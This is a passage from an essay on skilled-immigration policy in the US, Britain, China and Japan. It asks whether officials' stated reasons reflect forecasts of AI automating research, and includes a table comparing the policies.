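The department's inspector general, Anthony D'Esposito, defended the suspension by saying that plenty of American graduates were looking for work (Hindustan Times' *‘H-1B is a business model’*). He did not argue that AI would soon reduce the companies' need for engineers of any nationality, though that argument would have suited the government's purpose. The reasons he and Vance gave are much older than current AI forecasts. Ortutay (2026), in *Trump admin suspends green cards to Microsoft*, notes that some of Trump's supporters have often attacked such programmes for undercutting American workers and students.

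Other people who want restrictions also argue mainly about competition for jobs. EIG, a research group that favours skilled immigration, quotes complaints from Senator Bernie Sanders on the left and Governor Ron DeSantis and the Heritage Foundation on the right. In November 2026 Representative Nick LaLota called for fewer H-1B visas to help graduates with student debt, and for more seasonal visas in farming, hotels and landscaping. Hindustan Times' *US Congressman seeks H-1B visa cuts, expansion of temporary work visas* gives no sign that AI influenced him, although his plan resembles Cowen's without the high-skilled part.

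These arguments also depend on an unstated forecast. Keeping out a foreign programmer helps an American graduate only while companies still hire programmers. If an automated coder arrived in May 2028, as one of the AI Futures calculations implied, the October suspension could protect a programming job for about a year and a half. In the slow case, the protection could last for decades, but so would the loss of what the foreign programmer would have contributed. The politicians who argue about Microsoft's engineers mostly seem to assume that the jobs will last.

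Governments abroad have also used money and visas to attract researchers, but they too have mainly given reasons other than AI timelines. Kraus points to China's K visa and Britain's £54 million Global Talent Fund. The fund is meant to attract 60 to 80 researchers over five years, at most about £900,000 each. It suits a short timeline because it pays for people who are already trained, but ministers presented it as support for science and economic growth. The same design would appeal to any government that wanted results before the next election.

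The table compares these decisions with changes that would make sense if officials expected AI to take over research soon and wanted as much research as possible done before then. The same forecast could also lead an official to lose interest in researchers altogether.

| Decision | Main reason given | Change that short timelines would favour |
|---|---|---|
| US charge on H-1B petitions, 2025 | Protect American workers from cheaper labour | Exempt AI researchers |
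| US lottery weighted by pay, 2025 | Favour better-paid workers | Compare pay across occupations, so that a senior event planner cannot outrank a young AI engineer |
| US suspension of Microsoft and others, 2026 | Alleged misuse, jobs for Americans | Exempt AI researchers |
| British talent fund, 2025 | Research and growth | Few, because it already recruits trained people |
| Chinese K visa, 2025 | Attract young graduates | Favour experienced researchers |
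| Japanese visas for shortage industries, 2024 | Fill vacancies | Assume more automation |

Japan comes closest to acting on a forecast, though not one about AI research. To set the intake for each industry, officials estimate how many workers the industry will lack in five years, then subtract the part of the shortage they expect higher productivity and more domestic recruitment to fill. If they expected robots to improve faster, they could raise the productivity estimate, which would lower the number of visas. The American measures contain no such estimate, so even a complete change in policymakers' views on AI would not require new rules.
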